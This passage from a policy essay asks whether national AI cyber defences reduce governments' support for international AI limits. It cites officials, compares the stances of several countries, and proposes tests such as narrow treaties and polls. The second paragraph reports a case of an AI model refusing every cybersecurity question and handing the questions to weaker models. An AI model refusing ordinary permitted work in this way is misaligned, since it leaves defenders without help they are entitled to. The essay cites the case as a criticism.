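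Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, comes closer. He warned against overregulating AI while urging companies to work with the government on defending infrastructure and competing with China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He makes both points together but does not seem to base the first on the second. Three weeks earlier, he had said that governments were "buying time" in a race between innovation and security (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*), which suggests that his opposition to overregulation does not come from confidence in the country's defences.

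Some people in Washington already make a different argument from defence, that restrictions on AI models take away tools defenders need. Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber policy at the Department of Defense, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that recent restrictions on advanced models are harming American cybersecurity. One of his examples is an Anthropic model that refused all questions about cybersecurity and passed them to less capable models. A government could use the same argument against an international limit long before it felt safe, so investment in AI defences may weaken support for limits sooner this way. The argument would be weaker against a limit that exempted defenders, if negotiators could write one.

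Officials who support international rules tend to say national measures are not enough. The Paris Call states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

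These statements fit the theory, but they do not show that better defences would change anyone's mind, because a government that wants an agreement for other reasons would say the same thing.

### Why these cases cannot show that defences matter

A comparison with the United States suggests that AI defences and support for international rules may go together in Britain, but possibly because the same events can cause both. Burnham's announcement came days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI, and he cited the attack as a reason for stronger defences at home. The attack cannot have prompted his call for a global agreement, because he had already proposed one in September (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). General alarm about AI is more likely to have caused both policies, much as concern about the climate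 can lead a country to build sea walls and cut emissions.

Each government's position also has explanations that have nothing to do with defences:

| | Position on international rules | Explanation other than defences |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Wants a G20 agreement | Controls little of the computing power behind frontier AI, so limits would cost it less |
| France | Hosted the Paris Call | Wants influence over the rules while it builds its own AI industry |
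| United States | Rejects international control | Wants to stay ahead of China, and its president distrusts international bodies |
| China | Favours cooperation, but signed neither declaration | Could gain from limits that slowed the leader, but not from rules its rivals wrote |

Changes within a country are better evidence than differences between countries, and they suggest that defences don't explain governments' positions on AI limits. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) describes how the United States introduced the first major UN resolution on AI and signed a Council of Europe treaty under President Joe Biden, then turned against international AI regulation in 2025 under Trump. American networks cannot have become safe enough within a few months to explain this reversal. Kraus attributes the wider retreat to Trump's influence, competition with China,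 pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success.

France had changed its position before Trump's election. In late 2023 it opposed European rules for general-purpose AI that it had proposed about 18 months earlier, and Kraus connects this with the rise of the French AI company Mistral. Three years later, France was hosting the Paris Call. Britain also changed its position, from refusing to sign a summit statement on AI in early 2025 to seeking the Manchester Compact. Its defences and its support for rules have both grown since early 2025. If defences were the main influence, we would expect its support to have fallen as they grew.

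Competition can also hide a real effect of defences. In the earlier example from the RAND race model that Abraham and colleagues built, racing costs each country 2, and a country that holds back alone still comes first 30 percent of the time. A country that values coming first over coming second by more than 10 will then race with or without a defence. A defence that halves the cost of racing to 1 makes a difference only for countries where that value is between 5 and 10, because below 5 restraint remains stable even with the defence. The United States and China may well be above 10, and if so, their refusal to accept limits is not evidence about the effect of defences. Countries with some frontier AI industry but no realistic hope of dominating the field would provide better evidence.

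### What evidence could settle it

The most useful test would be to see which limits a government resists. If better cyber defences weaken support for limits, a country that has just secured its networks should become less interested in restricting AI hacking tools, but no less interested in rules about biological weapons or loss of control. A country that mainly wants to win the AI race would oppose all limits that slow it down, whatever danger they address. Trump's rejection of any scheme to control AI looks more like the second pattern.

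At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. If governments voted on several narrow agreements like this, researchers could more easily compare each country's vote with its protection against the danger that the agreement covers.

Researchers also need cases where a government's defences improve or deteriorate for reasons unrelated to its views on AI. British spending would not qualify, because the alarm that prompted it also prompted the proposed compact. A better case would be an American company giving its best defensive AI to some allied governments a year before others, in an order based on something like language or time zone. A sudden loss of access would also work if the supplier did not choose whom to cut off based on their views on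 regulation. Researchers could then compare how governments with and without access changed their negotiating positions.

Polls can help only if they ask people to make trade-offs, since voters may well support both stronger cyber defences and an international agreement, just as Europeans support both adaptation and emissions cuts. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents about a real improvement in their country's defences, then ask everyone how much economic growth they would give up for an agreement on AI limits. The same experiment with civil servants who advise on AI treaties would be smaller but more relevant.

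The most direct evidence would be governments' instructions to their negotiators. Officials who expect new defences to let them hold out for weaker limits would have to tell their delegation, and archives or leaks might eventually show whether any did.
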